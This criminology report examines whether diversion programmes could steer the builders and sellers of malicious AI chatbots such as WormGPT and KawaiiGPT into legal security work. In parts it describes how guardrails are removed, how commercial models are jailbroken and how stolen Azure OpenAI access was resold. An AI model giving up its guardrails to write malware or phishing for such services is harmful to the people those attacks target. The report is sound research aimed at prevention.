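# Diverting skilled people from building malicious AI tools into legitimate security work

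## What diversion means and how it could reduce the supply of malicious AI tools

In criminology, diversion means steering a person away from offending or prosecution and into support, training or legal work. Police have long used it with young people who commit ordinary offences, and since the late 2010s a few forces have tried it with young hackers. It might also apply to people who build and sell AI tools for crime, such as chatbots that write malware (software that damages or takes over a computer) and phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money).

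Diversion tries to steer people who could build malicious AI tools towards legitimate security work. For example, a nineteen-year-old programmer who can run a language model on a rented server and remove its refusals could advertise it on a criminal forum as a hacking assistant and charge a monthly fee. The programmer could instead look for flaws in company websites and report them for a bug bounty, a payment that an organisation makes to outsiders who find flaws in its systems. Money, friends, the fear of arrest, and whether anyone has told the programmer about bug bounties all affect this choice. If a programme changes what enough people choose, fewer malicious AI tools might go on sale, unless other sellers step in.

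Nobody has evaluated a diversion programme for people who make, maintain or sell malicious AI tools. Most of what criminologists know comes from studying young hackers and people who run or buy attack-for-hire services.

### Malicious AI tools and the market for them

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to answer or continue whatever a user types. Companies that offer these models to the public add guardrails, which are training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. A malicious AI tool is a language model, or a service built on one, that is made or sold for crime. Its main attraction is usually that it does not refuse such requests. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), a yearly cybercrime assessment from the EU's police agency, describes models that criminals build, or adapt from legitimate products, to remove ethical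 constraints and filters. Criminals can also feed a model malware samples or fraud guides to make its output more useful to them.

One way to build a malicious AI tool is to pass each customer's request to the model behind a commercial chatbot, along with a jailbreak, which is wording that gets a model past its guardrails. Another is to start from an open-weight model, whose parameters (the numbers that encode what the model has learned) anyone can download, run and alter. The company behind a commercial model can cut off the first kind of tool by cancelling the builder's access, though a researcher interviewed for The Record's *"WormGPT" for sale on dark web in 2025* expected a cat-and-mouse game. Nobody can cancel access to a copy on the builder's own machine.

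Some malicious AI tools take little work to build. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) reproduces a forum post in which people who were apparently the makers of one much-publicised crime chatbot admitted that it was only an unrestricted model. It ran on GPT-J 6B, an open-weight model, and they pointed out that anyone could do as well by using the same model or jailbreaking ChatGPT. This matters for diversion because tools that are easy to make are also easy to replace.

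Much of the trade happens on underground forums, where people teach hacking and buy and sell criminal tools and services. They are laid out like hobby forums, with threads grouped into boards by topic. Some are on the open web, while others require an anonymity network such as Tor. Europol treats them as the main entry point for aspiring cybercriminals, who find tutorials there, build up trust and meet recruiters. A newcomer can therefore learn, find partners and start selling on one site.

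According to Hughes and colleagues, a small number of skilled people built and used their own tools in the 1980s and early 1990s. Later, developers sold tools to others. The tools were hard to use, so a trade grew in helping customers set them up. Eventually, it became more profitable to bundle the tools with this help and charge for access. This is cybercrime-as-a-service, in which criminals rent out tools and support so that buyers need little skill. For example, one group breaks into company networks and sells access to them, while another rents out a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

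A crime chatbot sold by subscription fits this pattern closely. The builder keeps the model running, takes the payments and handles complaints, and the buyer types a request. One builder may serve many buyers, so moving that person into legal work could in principle take the tool away from all of them. But those buyers still have money to spend, which gives anyone else who can set up the same service a reason to do so.

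### Cyber-dependent crime

Police and researchers usually separate cyber-dependent crime, which people can commit only with computers, from cyber-enabled crime, which covers older offences that computers make easier. Cyber-dependent crime includes hacking, malware and denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops responding. The Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes in England and Wales, adds that in these crimes the device is both the tool and the target. Fraud is the standard example of cyber-enabled crime.

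Collier and Hutchings, in *Cybercrime*, doubt that cyber-dependent crime can be clearly separated from older kinds of crime. Ransomware counts as cyber-dependent because it is malware that locks a victim's files, but demanding a ransom is a very old crime. A denial-of-service attack resembles a protest that blocks a doorway.

Malicious AI tools can be used for both hacking and fraud, since a chatbot that writes malware can also write phishing emails. The builder may never personally break into a computer or defraud anyone, and may offend only by supplying the tool. *Counting Cybercrimes Reduction* (Levi, 2020) includes among online offences possessing, making or supplying articles for use in fraud, where "articles" covers computer programs and stored data.

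This distinction affects who gets help. Britain's Cyber Choices programme is for people at risk of cyber-dependent crime or on the cusp of it, according to its leaflet for parents, *Know their digital world*. A person who sells a phishing chatbot but has never hacked anything could easily fall outside that description. Some research has the same limit. In *Interventions for cyber offenders*, van 't Zand, Matthijsse and colleagues (2021) cover only cyber-dependent crime because they assume that hackers differ more from ordinary offenders, in character and motive, than online fraudsters do. If builders of crime chatbots are more like small-time fraudsters than hackers, we may learn rather little about them from what works on hackers.

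### Deterrence, diversion and desistance

Deterrence works through fear of punishment. General deterrence is aimed at anyone who might offend, while special deterrence is meant to stop a convicted person from reoffending. In the theory that van 't Zand and colleagues set out, a penalty deters better the more certain, severe and swift would-be offenders believe it to be, so a seller who believes that police cannot trace him will not worry much about the maximum sentence.

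Diversion aims to keep people out of court and give them a lawful way to act on the motive behind the crime. A criminal record gets in the way of legal work, and prosecution can put a beginner among more committed offenders. Levi describes positive diversion, which redirects behaviour without trying to suppress it entirely, and gives the example of moving young people from illegal graffiti into legal urban art.

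Hacking seems a good candidate for diversion. Collier and Hutchings point out that the word originally meant experimenting with technology, not crime. In the American computer laboratories of the 1950s and 1960s, hackers sometimes pushed systems to breaking point to find behaviour that the designers had not expected. Companies pay people to test systems for flaws, which still takes that habit of mind.

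Whether the graffiti example applies to people who build malicious AI tools depends on their motives. Those who enjoy solving puzzles can find plenty of legal ones. Those who sell a chatbot for the income need a legal income before the criminal one runs out. There may be no legal substitute for those who enjoy breaking the law.

Desistance is the process by which a person stops offending for good. It can happen with or without a programme. Van 't Zand and colleagues describe it as a process of trial and error that the offender has to begin and others can at most support. Relapse is normal, so a single slip within a year does not show that nothing has changed.

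These terms can overlap in a single police visit to a teenager's home. The officer warns the boy that police know what he bought online, which is deterrence. She does this instead of arresting him, which is diversion from court. Before leaving, she mentions a security apprenticeship, which is positive diversion. Two months later he gives up hacking, so he has begun to desist, but it would be very hard to say which part of the visit caused this, or whether he was already bored with hacking.

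Deterrence and diversion can also conflict. According to van 't Zand and colleagues, courts have to balance a punishment heavy enough to discourage others against one that lets a young first offender return to ordinary life. If a builder sells a crime chatbot for a year and then gets training and introductions to employers, other builders may conclude that selling one is a reasonable first step in a career. Entry rules can limit this problem. The Dutch programme Hack_Right, for example, is for first-time offenders who want to take responsibility. But a conviction that shuts a skilled person out of security work is also harmful, because it leaves criminal forums as the place where the skill still earns money.

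### Entry, exit and replacement

The number of people building malicious AI tools rises as newcomers start and falls as others quit or go to prison. If each month *E* people start and a share *x* of current builders leave, the number settles at *E*/*x*, where arrivals equal departures. In a hypothetical case where ten people start each month and one builder in ten leaves, the number settles at 100.

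Suppose a programme deters two of the ten newcomers each month. The number of active builders gradually falls to 80. It also falls to 80 if a programme instead persuades active builders to leave sooner, so that 12.5 per cent leave each month rather than 10. A one-off police operation that removes twenty builders reaches 80 immediately, but if the entry and exit rates stay the same, the number returns to about 90 after seven months and keeps rising towards 100. A lasting reduction requires a lasting change in one of these rates, and the main theoretical attraction of diversion over occasional enforcement is that it could bring about such a change.

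This arithmetic leaves out replacement, in which another builder or tool fills the gap left by one that has gone. The departing builder's customers remain, and their demand may draw in someone who would otherwise have stayed out. If three of every four departing builders are replaced this way, diverting twenty reduces the number of builders by five. Sometimes an existing seller takes on the customers instead, so the number of builders falls but the number of users does not. Europol reports that when a criminal forum collapses, successors appear within weeks. Chatbots may be easier or harder to replace than forums, but this is a reason to take replacement seriously.

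School lessons about computer law and programmes for teenagers on the cusp of offending aim to keep people from entering the market for malicious tools, and news of an arrest can also deter them. Prison removes sellers for the length of the sentence and for as long as any fear remains afterwards. Takedowns, in which police seize the servers of a forum or a criminal service, push some sellers out and make it more expensive for the others to start again. Diversion can reduce entry and encourage exit, since it may keep a curious teenager from ever selling anything and may give an established seller legitimate work to move into.

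It is harder to prevent others from replacing developers who stop building these tools. Each person a programme diverts is one fewer possible successor, which helps if few people can do the job but makes little difference if thousands can. General deterrence may discourage some successors, and stronger guardrails may make it harder for them to build tools on commercial models, but neither removes the demand for those tools.

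### Why the outcomes are hard to measure

A programme's success is usually measured by proven reoffending, meaning a new offence that appears in official records after a starting date. Little cybercrime appears in those records. Victims have no central place to report it, as Collier and Hutchings note, so police, online platforms and banks each hold only some of the reports. Levi adds that some reported offences, many of them across borders, are never prosecuted. *Cyber Prevent* (2026), the British National Crime Agency's evaluation of its own programme, excludes undetected and unprosecuted behaviour.

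Police records may not reveal even a large difference in how well diversion programmes work. Suppose, for illustration, that police catch one cyber offender in fifty, and that 50 of a programme's 100 participants keep offending. The records would show about one new offence. If only 25 kept offending, the records would show one or none, so an evaluator could not tell the two programmes apart from the records. Participation may also change the odds of detection, because officers may watch people they have met, and those people may learn to hide better.

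Offending tends to peak in the teens and fall in adulthood, a pattern that criminologists call the age-crime curve. Most young people who join a programme at fifteen would therefore probably offend less at twenty even without it. To separate the programme's effect from growing up, an evaluator needs a comparison group of similar people who did not get the intervention. The National Crime Agency had no comparison group and makes no causal claim. Even a comparison group can mislead if the programme takes only people who are already sorry and eager to change, because they were more likely to stop anyway.

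No programme records whether its participants would otherwise have built malicious AI tools. Perhaps very few would have. If one in 200 would have, a programme with 1,000 participants would include five future builders. It could turn all five into security testers without visibly changing its reoffending rate. It could also do well with the other 995 and fail with those five.

Counting malicious AI tools is an unreliable way to judge a diversion programme. According to The Record, many of the uncensored models on criminal forums are called WormGPT, after a tool from 2023, so the number of names is a poor guide to the number of builders. Hughes and colleagues also warn that their data, which come from public forums, do not cover invitation-only groups, and that some of these communities may have moved to services like Discord and Telegram. If advertisements fell in the year after a diversion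 programme opened, the builders might have found better work or a more private place to sell.

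## Who builds malicious AI tools and what it takes

The builder of WormGPT, a malicious 2023 chatbot whose name later sellers copied, sold it under the forum handle "Last". In August 2023 he described his career to Krebs on Security (2023), a cybercrime news site that had traced him through an old forum nickname. He was 23, from Portugal, and had recently finished a degree in information technology.

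By his own account, Last took up computers at 13 and soon hoped to make a living from bug bounties. He dated this to 2013 and also mentioned some "greyhat" activity, which usually means hacking without permission but without meaning harm. He learned to program in 2015. In 2017, when his family was short of money, he started selling products on hacking forums to help his parents. He said these were not criminal at first, but that he sold criminal ones too from 2019 until a few months before the interview. He now saw WormGPT as his way back into legal work.

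Krebs on Security found forum posts that fit the later part of this story. In August 2022 Last advertised a program that stole data and recorded what victims typed, and he kept selling it for many months. He also sold a modified version of another data-stealing program and a service that scrambled other malware sellers' code so that their customers could not copy or change it. Last is the only source for the bug bounties and the trouble at home, and he had good reason to tell a sympathetic version because he was speaking to a journalist who had just connected him to a crime tool.

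If the story is true, Last knew about bug bounties for about six years before he sold anything criminal, so a police officer who mentioned them would have told him nothing new. He says he lacked money at about 17. Bug bounties are a poor way to earn it, because hunters earn nothing until they find a flaw that somebody will pay for.

Last said he did 30 to 35 per cent of the work on WormGPT and other coders did the rest. He claimed about 200 paying customers, at 500 to 5,000 euros per licence, but said money was not his motive. He had also begun to add guardrails, and said WormGPT now refused requests about murder, drug trafficking, kidnapping, child sexual abuse, ransomware and financial crime. It also partly blocked business email compromise, he said, a fraud in which someone poses as a boss or supplier to get a fake invoice paid. The first advertisement had promised help with "all sorts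 of illegal stuff". By August a new one had replaced it, stressing privacy and the absence of limits.

WormGPT's seller talked of going straight but still marketed the tool to criminals. In late July 2023 he told a forum user that malware written by WormGPT would almost certainly get past most antivirus programs. He had also started promoting the tool on Exploit, a forum for much more serious criminals than HackForums, where he began. His talk of going straight may have been for the press. He may also have meant it and wanted to keep taking criminals' money until honest customers arrived, like many people who try to leave an illegal trade.

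Krebs on Security mentioned no arrest or charge. The makers closed WormGPT soon after the interview and blamed press coverage. The article ends with Last's plan to go legal, which is not evidence that he was successfully diverted.

### Services built on other people's models

WormGPT ran on GPT-J 6B, a model that Last and his partners had no part in creating. According to Hughes and colleagues, essentially nobody in the criminal underground has the money or knowledge to develop a leading language model. How much skill a builder needs depends on how they get hold of one.

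The easiest method is to put a web page in front of a commercial model and charge for access. Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic study of such tools in *Malla*. They searched 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums, covering November 2022 to October 2023, and found 25 advertisements for 14 services. They then added 198 free chatbots from Poe and FlowGPT, two public websites where users can build and share custom chatbots. The 212 tools ran on eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 2. Those models are now years out of date, but the study's findings about the sellers are still useful.

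Only 14 of the 212 tools were for sale, so the total is not a count of criminal businesses. To find the free ones, the researchers picked out chatbots whose descriptions a text classifier had flagged as unsuitable for work. They counted a chatbot as malicious if it gave a usable answer to a malicious request at least once in three attempts. Some of the 163 people who owned these chatbots may have wanted an unrestricted chatbot for erotic fiction and never thought about crime. The chatbots on FlowGPT averaged 10,603 uses each, compared with 3,846 for a sample of 100 popular ordinary chatbots on the same site.

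Eleven vendors offered the 14 services. The account that sold WormGPT was created in January 2021, but most of the others were registered after February 2023 and did little except promote these tools. Their owners could have been newcomers who saw an opening when ChatGPT became famous, or experienced criminals using new accounts. A police programme for people close to offending might reach the newcomers but would probably come too late for the experienced criminals.

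Some vendors may have built nothing. Lin and colleagues paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BlackhatGPT and never received access to any of them. WormGPT did exist, since the security firm SlashNext had tested it. The seller of DarkBERT became suspicious when the researchers asked what it could do and refused to deal with them, either out of caution or because he had no product. Selling a chatbot that doesn't exist takes a good advertisement and no programming, so a scheme that offers hacking courses has little to offer people who do this.

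The researchers obtained nine working services of varying quality. DarkGPT and EscapeGPT, for example, were good at producing malicious code that compiled and that VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, did not flag. By March 2024 only four of the nine still worked. Two had disappeared along with their websites, and three had stopped working when OpenAI retired the old models they ran on. The builders of those three could have switched to a newer model but apparently did not think it worth the effort.

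### Altered open-weight models

A builder who does not want to depend on a company can run an open-weight model, usually one that someone else has already altered. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) searched Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing models, for uncensored models, which answer harmful requests instead of refusing them. The site held about 700,000 language models in June 2024, too many to test one by one, so the researchers used the descriptions people post with their models to work out which model came from which. They started with 1,218 models known to be uncensored and had a program infer the status of the others in a set of 17,104. It labelled 11,598 as uncensored. The researchers tested a random 84 of these, and all were uncensored.

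The 11,598 models do not represent 11,598 builders, because about three-quarters were compressed copies, existing models that someone had shrunk to run on a cheaper machine. Uncensored models are not necessarily criminal either. The most downloaded model on the list, with over 19 million downloads, was Mistral-7B-v0.1, a general-purpose model that came without any moderation.

Most of the uses the researchers found were unrelated to hacking. Of the 52 websites they identified that ran on uncensored models, 37 offered sexual role-play and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. They also found 229 open-source programs that used these models and judged 14 of them malicious, but all 14 were for sexual role-play or storytelling.

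One of the websites that offered hacking help belongs to WhiteRabbitNeo, a company that makes its own models for offensive security. Lin and colleagues class its service as malicious, but Hughes and colleagues describe it as a tool for penetration testing, in which a client pays someone to break into its systems and report how. The company publishes its models openly and sells access under its own name. For a programmer who enjoys making models good at hacking, it is about the closest legal equivalent to WormGPT, though criminals can use the product too.

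The same study found 32 posts about uncensored models on three underground forums. Twenty advertised tools. In the other twelve, knowledgeable users explained to newcomers how to set up a private alternative to WormGPT or FraudGPT, and one supplied a ready-made script. These users were helping to spread malicious AI tools for free, so a programme that looked for sellers would miss them, and a better-paid legitimate job might not tempt them.

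Outsiders often cannot tell whether a tool is a web page in front of a commercial model or an altered model on the builder's own server. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested two tools from 2025. One of them, WormGPT 4, is a subscription service that its makers began promoting in late September of that year. Its Telegram channel has 571 subscribers. The makers will not say what model it uses or whether they altered it. They also sell the full source code, so a buyer with a little technical skill could start a competing service.

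KawaiiGPT's creator publishes it for free on GitHub, and Unit 42 often had it running within five minutes. The creator claims more than 500 registered users, though only 180 people had joined the tool's Telegram channel by early November 2025. The creator also claims to have built a custom model, but a weekly report to users mentions work involving Grok and Claude, which are commercial models. The same report covers running costs and thanks people for their support. Apart from the software's purpose, the creator runs it like a typical small volunteer open-source project, and seems to do it for the audience.

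Unit 42 concludes that tools like these give almost anyone abilities once limited to skilled attackers. In its tests, WormGPT 4 wrote a working script to encrypt files on a Windows computer, along with a ransom note. KawaiiGPT's attack code was more basic. The tests show that the tools do what the advertisements promise, at least for professional testers, but not that any beginner has carried out an attack with one. Unit 42 also belongs to a company that sells protection against such attacks.

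### Stolen access and the Storm-2139 case

Other sellers steal access to a commercial model and resell it. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia for doing this with its Azure OpenAI Service, which rents OpenAI's models to businesses. The judge let the company seize a website the group relied on. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, who were in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

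In *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), Microsoft alleges that members of a network it calls Storm-2139 collected customers' access credentials that had been exposed publicly online, used them to get into AI services, changed what the services would do, and sold access to others with instructions. It says the buyers mostly made sexual images, including images of celebrities who had not consented. Because Storm-2139 was not selling help with malware or phishing, lessons from it may not apply to crime chatbots, but it shows more clearly than they do how the work can be divided.

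Microsoft sorts the network's members into creators, who wrote the software, providers, who adapted it and sold it at various prices, and users. It describes all four defendants as primary developers, but its diagram of the network shows only one of them, "cg-dot" from Hong Kong, as a creator and the other three as providers. One of those three, "Fiz", seems to be a student, since the LinkedIn profile that Microsoft reproduces lists a computer programming course in Iran. After the seizure, several suspected members wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame each other. One tip claimed that the group's server had more than 3,500 users, but this is weak evidence because the sender was trying to get someone else into trouble.

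Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* relies on American laws against computer fraud, copyright circumvention and trademark abuse. The case is civil, so the defendants can lose money and websites but cannot be sent to prison. In February 2025 Microsoft said it was preparing to refer members of the group to criminal investigators in the United States and elsewhere, and was withholding the names of two members in Illinois and Florida to avoid interfering. The legal news service Law360's listing of the case, *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024), gives no outcome. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, which lists the company's operations with entries up to June 2026, mentions the seizure of the group's web domains but no arrests.

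The list does record arrests and sentences in other cases. The closest to a malicious AI tool is RaccoonO365, a service that sold phishing kits and later added an AI-powered product to help customers send more phishing messages. Investigators arrested people in Nigeria over it in December 2025. In February 2026 an Egyptian court sentenced members of another phishing-kit business, Fake ONNX, to two to three years in prison, though Microsoft does not mention any use of AI in that case. Both groups sold tools to other criminals, as sellers of crime chatbots do, so these cases are probably the best guide we have to what might happen to a builder whom the police catch.

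### Much talk and little reported success

Sellers and security companies both gain from making malicious AI tools sound powerful. Hughes and colleagues looked instead at what people on underground forums say to each other. They used CrimeBB, a collection of more than 100 million posts that the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre has copied from underground forums and chat channels over more than 15 years. They searched it for terms such as "LLM", "GPT" and "vibe coding" (getting an AI system to write a program from a description in ordinary language), and kept the 97,895 matching threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and 10 December 2025.

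A program grouped the threads into 122 topics, 11 of them about AI. Two researchers read 3,203 threads closely. They chose 300 at random across forums and dates, and another 300 at random across the topics. A language model running on the researchers' own machines picked the other 2,603 because they seemed to be about coding or hacking with AI. One of the two researchers also read more than 20,000 other discussions to get a general sense of the forums.

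The random samples were important because the language model found longer and more interesting threads, but those alone would have suggested that forum users discussed little except AI coding. About four in five of the model's choices were relevant. Its labels for whether a poster had actually overcome some obstacle with AI were nearly always wrong, so the researchers ignored them.

AI coding tools spread quickly in early 2026, so the researchers extended the collection to 10 July 2026. It then held 175,290 threads, and they read 575 of them.

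Researchers use the name "Dark AI" for chatbots that sellers advertise as having no guardrails, often with a claim of extra training on hacking material. Until late 2024, developers announced new ones on most of the major forums. Many users asked for free access. Users also discussed the future of AI crime at length, and some posted excitedly about getting a chatbot to talk about something illegal, usually in very general terms. Hardly anyone described doing anything with the tools. Users complained that they could not get working code out of them without a lot of expert guidance, and the researchers found no significant evidence that beginners had learned to hack from the tools or used them to make working programs. Even WormGPT, the most famous of these tools, never had as many as 25 discussion threads at any one time.

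Interest in Dark AI fell from early 2024, and people turned to jailbreaking ordinary commercial models. By the end of that year they were complaining about jailbreaks too, because they often stopped working within a week. Some moved to older open-weight models that no company could change, and found them slower and less capable. In the first half of 2026 Claude became a standard tool on the forums, as it did in the software industry, mostly for the ordinary programming that an illegal business needs. Beginners still complained that they could not get anything useful without knowing how to program. More people were also selling fake access to Claude.

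There is some evidence on the other side. In the 2023 data, Lin and colleagues found four services that kept getting good reviews, but those reviews were on the sellers' own listings, where friends of the seller can post as easily as customers. A better objection is that criminals who find a tool that works have good reason to keep it secret. Hughes and colleagues accept this but point out that forum members win status by showing off a method that works. When something works, other people usually start selling guides and add-ons for it, but the researchers found no such trade around Dark AI.

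This is fairly convincing evidence about Dark AI. It is weaker evidence on whether AI helps criminals in general, since people who get what they need from an ordinary coding assistant have no reason to discuss a crime chatbot. It also suggests that many of the builders' customers were curious beginners who soon lost interest.

### Skills and roles

Building a malicious AI tool takes less technical skill than the advertisements imply. An ordinary web developer can set up the service and keep it running. Others have already done the harder work of altering models so that they stop refusing requests, and have put the results online for free.

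Selling may be the harder part. A buyer on an underground forum can't complain to the authorities if a sale goes wrong, and the researchers lost payments of their own. Last had an advantage because, when WormGPT appeared, he had been on HackForums for over two years and had already sold malware there for months. Hughes and colleagues argue more broadly that the success of a cybercrime service depends more on administration, organisation and business skill than on code.

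One person can do all of these jobs, or several people can share them. Last, the front man for WormGPT, says he also wrote about a third of it. In Storm-2139, some people wrote the software and others sold it. If a programme moved a seller like Last into legal work, the other coders would still have the product but would need to find someone customers trusted to sell it. If it moved one of the coders instead, the front man would probably only need to find another web developer.

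The members of such a group would not all suit the same legal job. Someone who wrote Storm-2139's software might make a good security tester, and so might whoever found the exposed credentials, since that person could have reported them to their owners instead of using them. A front man who is good at advertising and calming angry customers has skills that many companies want, but he probably wouldn't be interested in a penetration testing course.

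## How people get into hacking and become sellers on forums

Researchers have not studied how builders of malicious AI tools get started. The closest evidence comes from people who hack, run attack-for-hire services or trade on underground forums. Many of them started with video games and moved into crime in small steps.

### From video games to a first sale

Loggen, Moneva and Leukfeldt (2024) reviewed 86 documents on cyber-dependent crime to work out the usual route into hacking. A young person becomes interested in technology and online games, meets others who hack, learns from them, and moves on to cybercrime.

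Martineau, Spiridon and Aiken (2024), in *Pathways to Criminal Hacking*, describe how ten self-described current or former criminal hackers got into hacking. All were men between 18 and 55, and six were in their twenties. They had mostly stolen login details or launched denial-of-service attacks, though some had used ransomware or traded stolen data. The researchers looked for participants at hacker conferences, through the police and security companies, and on forums. Most chose to talk by text chat to protect their identity.

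Nine of the ten men were interested in computers before they were 12, and most had started using one between the ages of four and eight. Their parents generally encouraged this or did not understand it. One man's parents let him use the computer for two or three hours a night because it made him happy and looked harmless. As they got older, most of the men spent more than eight hours a day online. Several found school easy and dull, and seven did badly at it, including one who said he got a single A* and otherwise Fs.

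Most of them also saw or suffered violence as children, and half had been anxious from an early age. Ten volunteers are too few to show whether this is typical, but a much larger sample offers some support. *Cyber offending predictors and pathways in middle adolescence* (Maras, Sweiry and colleagues, 2024) studied 13,277 teenagers in the UK Millennium Cohort Study, which has followed a large group of British children since infancy, and found a link between violence among parents and cyber offending by the child. Most children from violent homes never hack anyone, so this is little help in deciding whom to approach, but it does suggest that some recruits to a diversion programme will need more than an introduction to an employer.

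All ten men had played video games as children, and most had modified games or made cheats. Making a cheat is good practice for hacking because a player has to work out how the game stores something like health or ammunition, change it, and get past any anti-cheat software. One man who grew up before online games broke the copy protection on game disks and sold the copies. Another wanted to get into restricted games, and later learned how denial-of-service attacks worked after somebody used one to knock him offline while he was playing. A third had spent time on forums about hacking the Xbox, and said that moving on from there "wasn't much of a leap".

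*Pathways Into Cyber Crime* (2017), by Britain's National Crime Agency, draws on the agency's intelligence and on officers' debriefs of people involved in cyber-dependent crime. It found that many of the young people had first come across cybercrime through gaming, though the agency warned that it had held relatively few debriefs. *From playing games to committing crimes* (Hughes, Collier and Hutchings, 2019) describes this route. A player looks for cheats, some of which are legal, finds them on an underground forum, gets to know people there, and may go on to more serious activity. Paying a "booter", an attack-for-hire service, to disconnect an opponent is a common next step and takes no skill.

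Most hackers played video games, but so do most boys. Making cheats or paying for attacks is a more informative sign of who might become a hacker, because fewer people do either.

Some customers of booters later become sellers. *Characterizing Eve* (Pastrana, Hutchings and colleagues, 2018) summarises earlier interviews and surveys of people who ran these services. Most were young men from North America who had heard about booters from other gamers and hackers, used them, and then set up their own. They said they did it mainly for the money but also enjoyed the challenge. A user of a malicious AI tool could become a seller even more easily, because someone who jailbreaks a chatbot for his own use already has most of what he needs to charge others for access.

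Few of the ten men remembered deciding to become criminals. "I didn't wake up one day to be a hacker," one of them said. That makes warnings hard to time, since someone who sees himself as a gamer may ignore advice for hackers.

Some of them could have gone into legitimate security work instead. One found several security flaws as a beginner and tried to tell the owners of the systems, who mostly ignored him. Another wanted to work in cyber security but could not afford the training. People who talk to a researcher about their crimes have some reason to stress their good intentions, but both stories are plausible.

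### Another route through fraud

Some people reach underground forums by routes other than gaming. *Cybercrime trajectories* (Hutchings, 2016) describes two separate paths into crimes that compromise data and financial security, one for hacking and one for fraud. Loggen and colleagues' review covers the hacking path. A companion review of 37 documents, *A systematic narrative review of pathways into, desistance from, and risk factors* of financial cybercrime, covers the fraud path. People on this path tend to come from ordinary crime or from hardship they see no lawful way out of, and wanting money quickly is one of the risk factors.

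Builders of malicious AI tools could come from hacking or from fraud. A vendor who takes payment for a chatbot that doesn't exist is committing fraud and may have no other interest in computers. WormGPT's seller had an early interest in programming, but by his own account he began selling because his family was short of money. Prevention work on gaming websites might have reached him at 13, but it would probably miss the fraudulent vendor.

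Research on teenage hackers is little help in understanding financial motives. *Primary drivers for teenagers' illegal hacking* (Savka, 2025), a review in a student journal, found that none of the ten studies it covered, all published since 2020, had considered money as a motive. This may not matter much for understanding why teenagers guess each other's passwords, but anyone studying why people rent out a crime chatbot by the month needs to ask about money.

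### How much each risk factor matters

Loggen and colleagues found 27 risk factors for starting cyber-dependent crime that were consistent across the literature. The most significant were being young, being male, having low self-control, having friends who break rules, and using the internet often. They summarised the research in words and did not combine the results into a single estimate for each factor. Seven of the documents they included were reviews that did not list the studies they covered, so they may have counted some studies more than once.

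*Risk factors for juvenile cybercrime* (Wissink, Standaert and colleagues, 2023) pooled ten studies of hacking, covering 72,218 young people. It defined hacking as getting into other people's computers or networks without permission. It reports each result as a correlation, *r*, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they move together perfectly. Squaring *r* gives the share of the differences between people that a factor accounts for statistically.

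| Risk factor | *r* with hacking | *r*² |
|---|---|---|
| Friends who break rules | 0.335 | 11% |
| Earlier rule-breaking online | 0.299 | 9% |
| Low moral standards | 0.233 | 5% |
| Low self-control | 0.127 | 2% |
| Earlier rule-breaking offline | 0.119 | 1% |
| Preoccupation with computers | 0.062 | 0.4% |

Friends came out as the most important factor, and being absorbed in computers hardly mattered, which doesn't match the popular picture of the obsessive loner. This also seems to conflict with Loggen and colleagues, who count frequent internet use among the leading factors. But frequent use is not the same as absorption, since a teenager can be online all day without caring about computers.

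Among school pupils, better computer skills went with slightly more hacking (*r* = 0.114), but among university students there was no relationship (*r* = 0.002). This may be because surveys count very simple intrusions. Savka notes that researchers disagree about whether skill encourages hacking, and some point out that a person can hack an account by guessing the password. If skill is also only weakly related to who goes on to sell malicious AI tools, a programme that selects only the most gifted young programmers will miss many future sellers.

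Researchers also disagree about self-control. Eight of the ten studies in Savka's review partly attributed hacking to low self-control. But one of the ten, which applied machine learning to an international survey that several of the others had also used, found that it predicted hacking poorly. The disagreement may partly come from who was studied, since Wissink and colleagues found a much stronger link between low self-control and hacking among school pupils (0.235) than among university students (0.064).

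The link between a teenager's hacking and his friends' hacking also has several possible explanations. Friends may teach him to hack, he may already hack and look for friends who do the same, or he may assume that his friends offend as much as he does. To separate these, researchers have to question the same people several times. In *Understanding cybercriminal behaviour among young people*, Weulen Kranenbarg, van der Toolen and Weerman did this in three rounds with Dutch students aged 12 to 25 on computing courses, a group they considered more likely than most to offend. Martineau and colleagues report from Weulen Kranenbarg's work on Dutch adolescents that young people who committed cyber-dependent crimes did not choose friends because they were also offenders. This makes it less likely that the whole link comes from hackers seeking each other out.

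None of these factors helps much in identifying individuals. Any secondary school has a fair number of boys who are often online and have poor self-control, and very few of them will ever sell anything on a forum. Wissink and colleagues also looked at each factor separately, so we cannot add the percentages together. A boy with rule-breaking friends, for example, probably has a history of breaking rules himself.

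### What people get from forums

Martineau and colleagues interviewed ten men, most of whom had learned mainly by trial and error. All ten had also gone to online groups or forums to find out more. This fits differential association, a criminological theory that Pastrana and colleagues use to explain underground forums. The theory holds that people learn crime from other people, as they learn anything else, and pick up both techniques and attitudes that make the crime seem acceptable.

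Some forum members share what they know for free. One man said of his forums that "the more you gave, the more you got back". Others charge for lessons, and buyers risk being swindled. Pastrana and colleagues found members who specialised in writing tutorials on attack tools, sometimes with a help desk for readers.

The researchers also measured when learners ask for help. They used a program to pick out questions posted by 34 people whom they had linked to cybercrime and who had been posting on Hackforums, one of the largest English-language hacking forums, for at least four years. Most of the 34 asked more than half of their questions in their first two years, though a few were still asking at the same rate after five or six. Learners would probably be most receptive to good answers and a legal place to practise during those first two years. But the researchers did not say whether ordinary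 members follow the same pattern, so a beginner's questions can't be used to identify a future seller.

Status is a large part of the attraction. One of the interviewed men had been bullied by other children for years, and said that online he felt like a magician and people respected him. On most forums, members award each other points as a sign of respect. They look down on "skids", beginners who run other people's tools without understanding them. Hughes and colleagues reproduce an exchange from 2025 in which a user explained how to hide malware from Windows' built-in antivirus with code from an AI model. Another member replied that if he worked in security and attackers used methods like this, he could go home after an hour.

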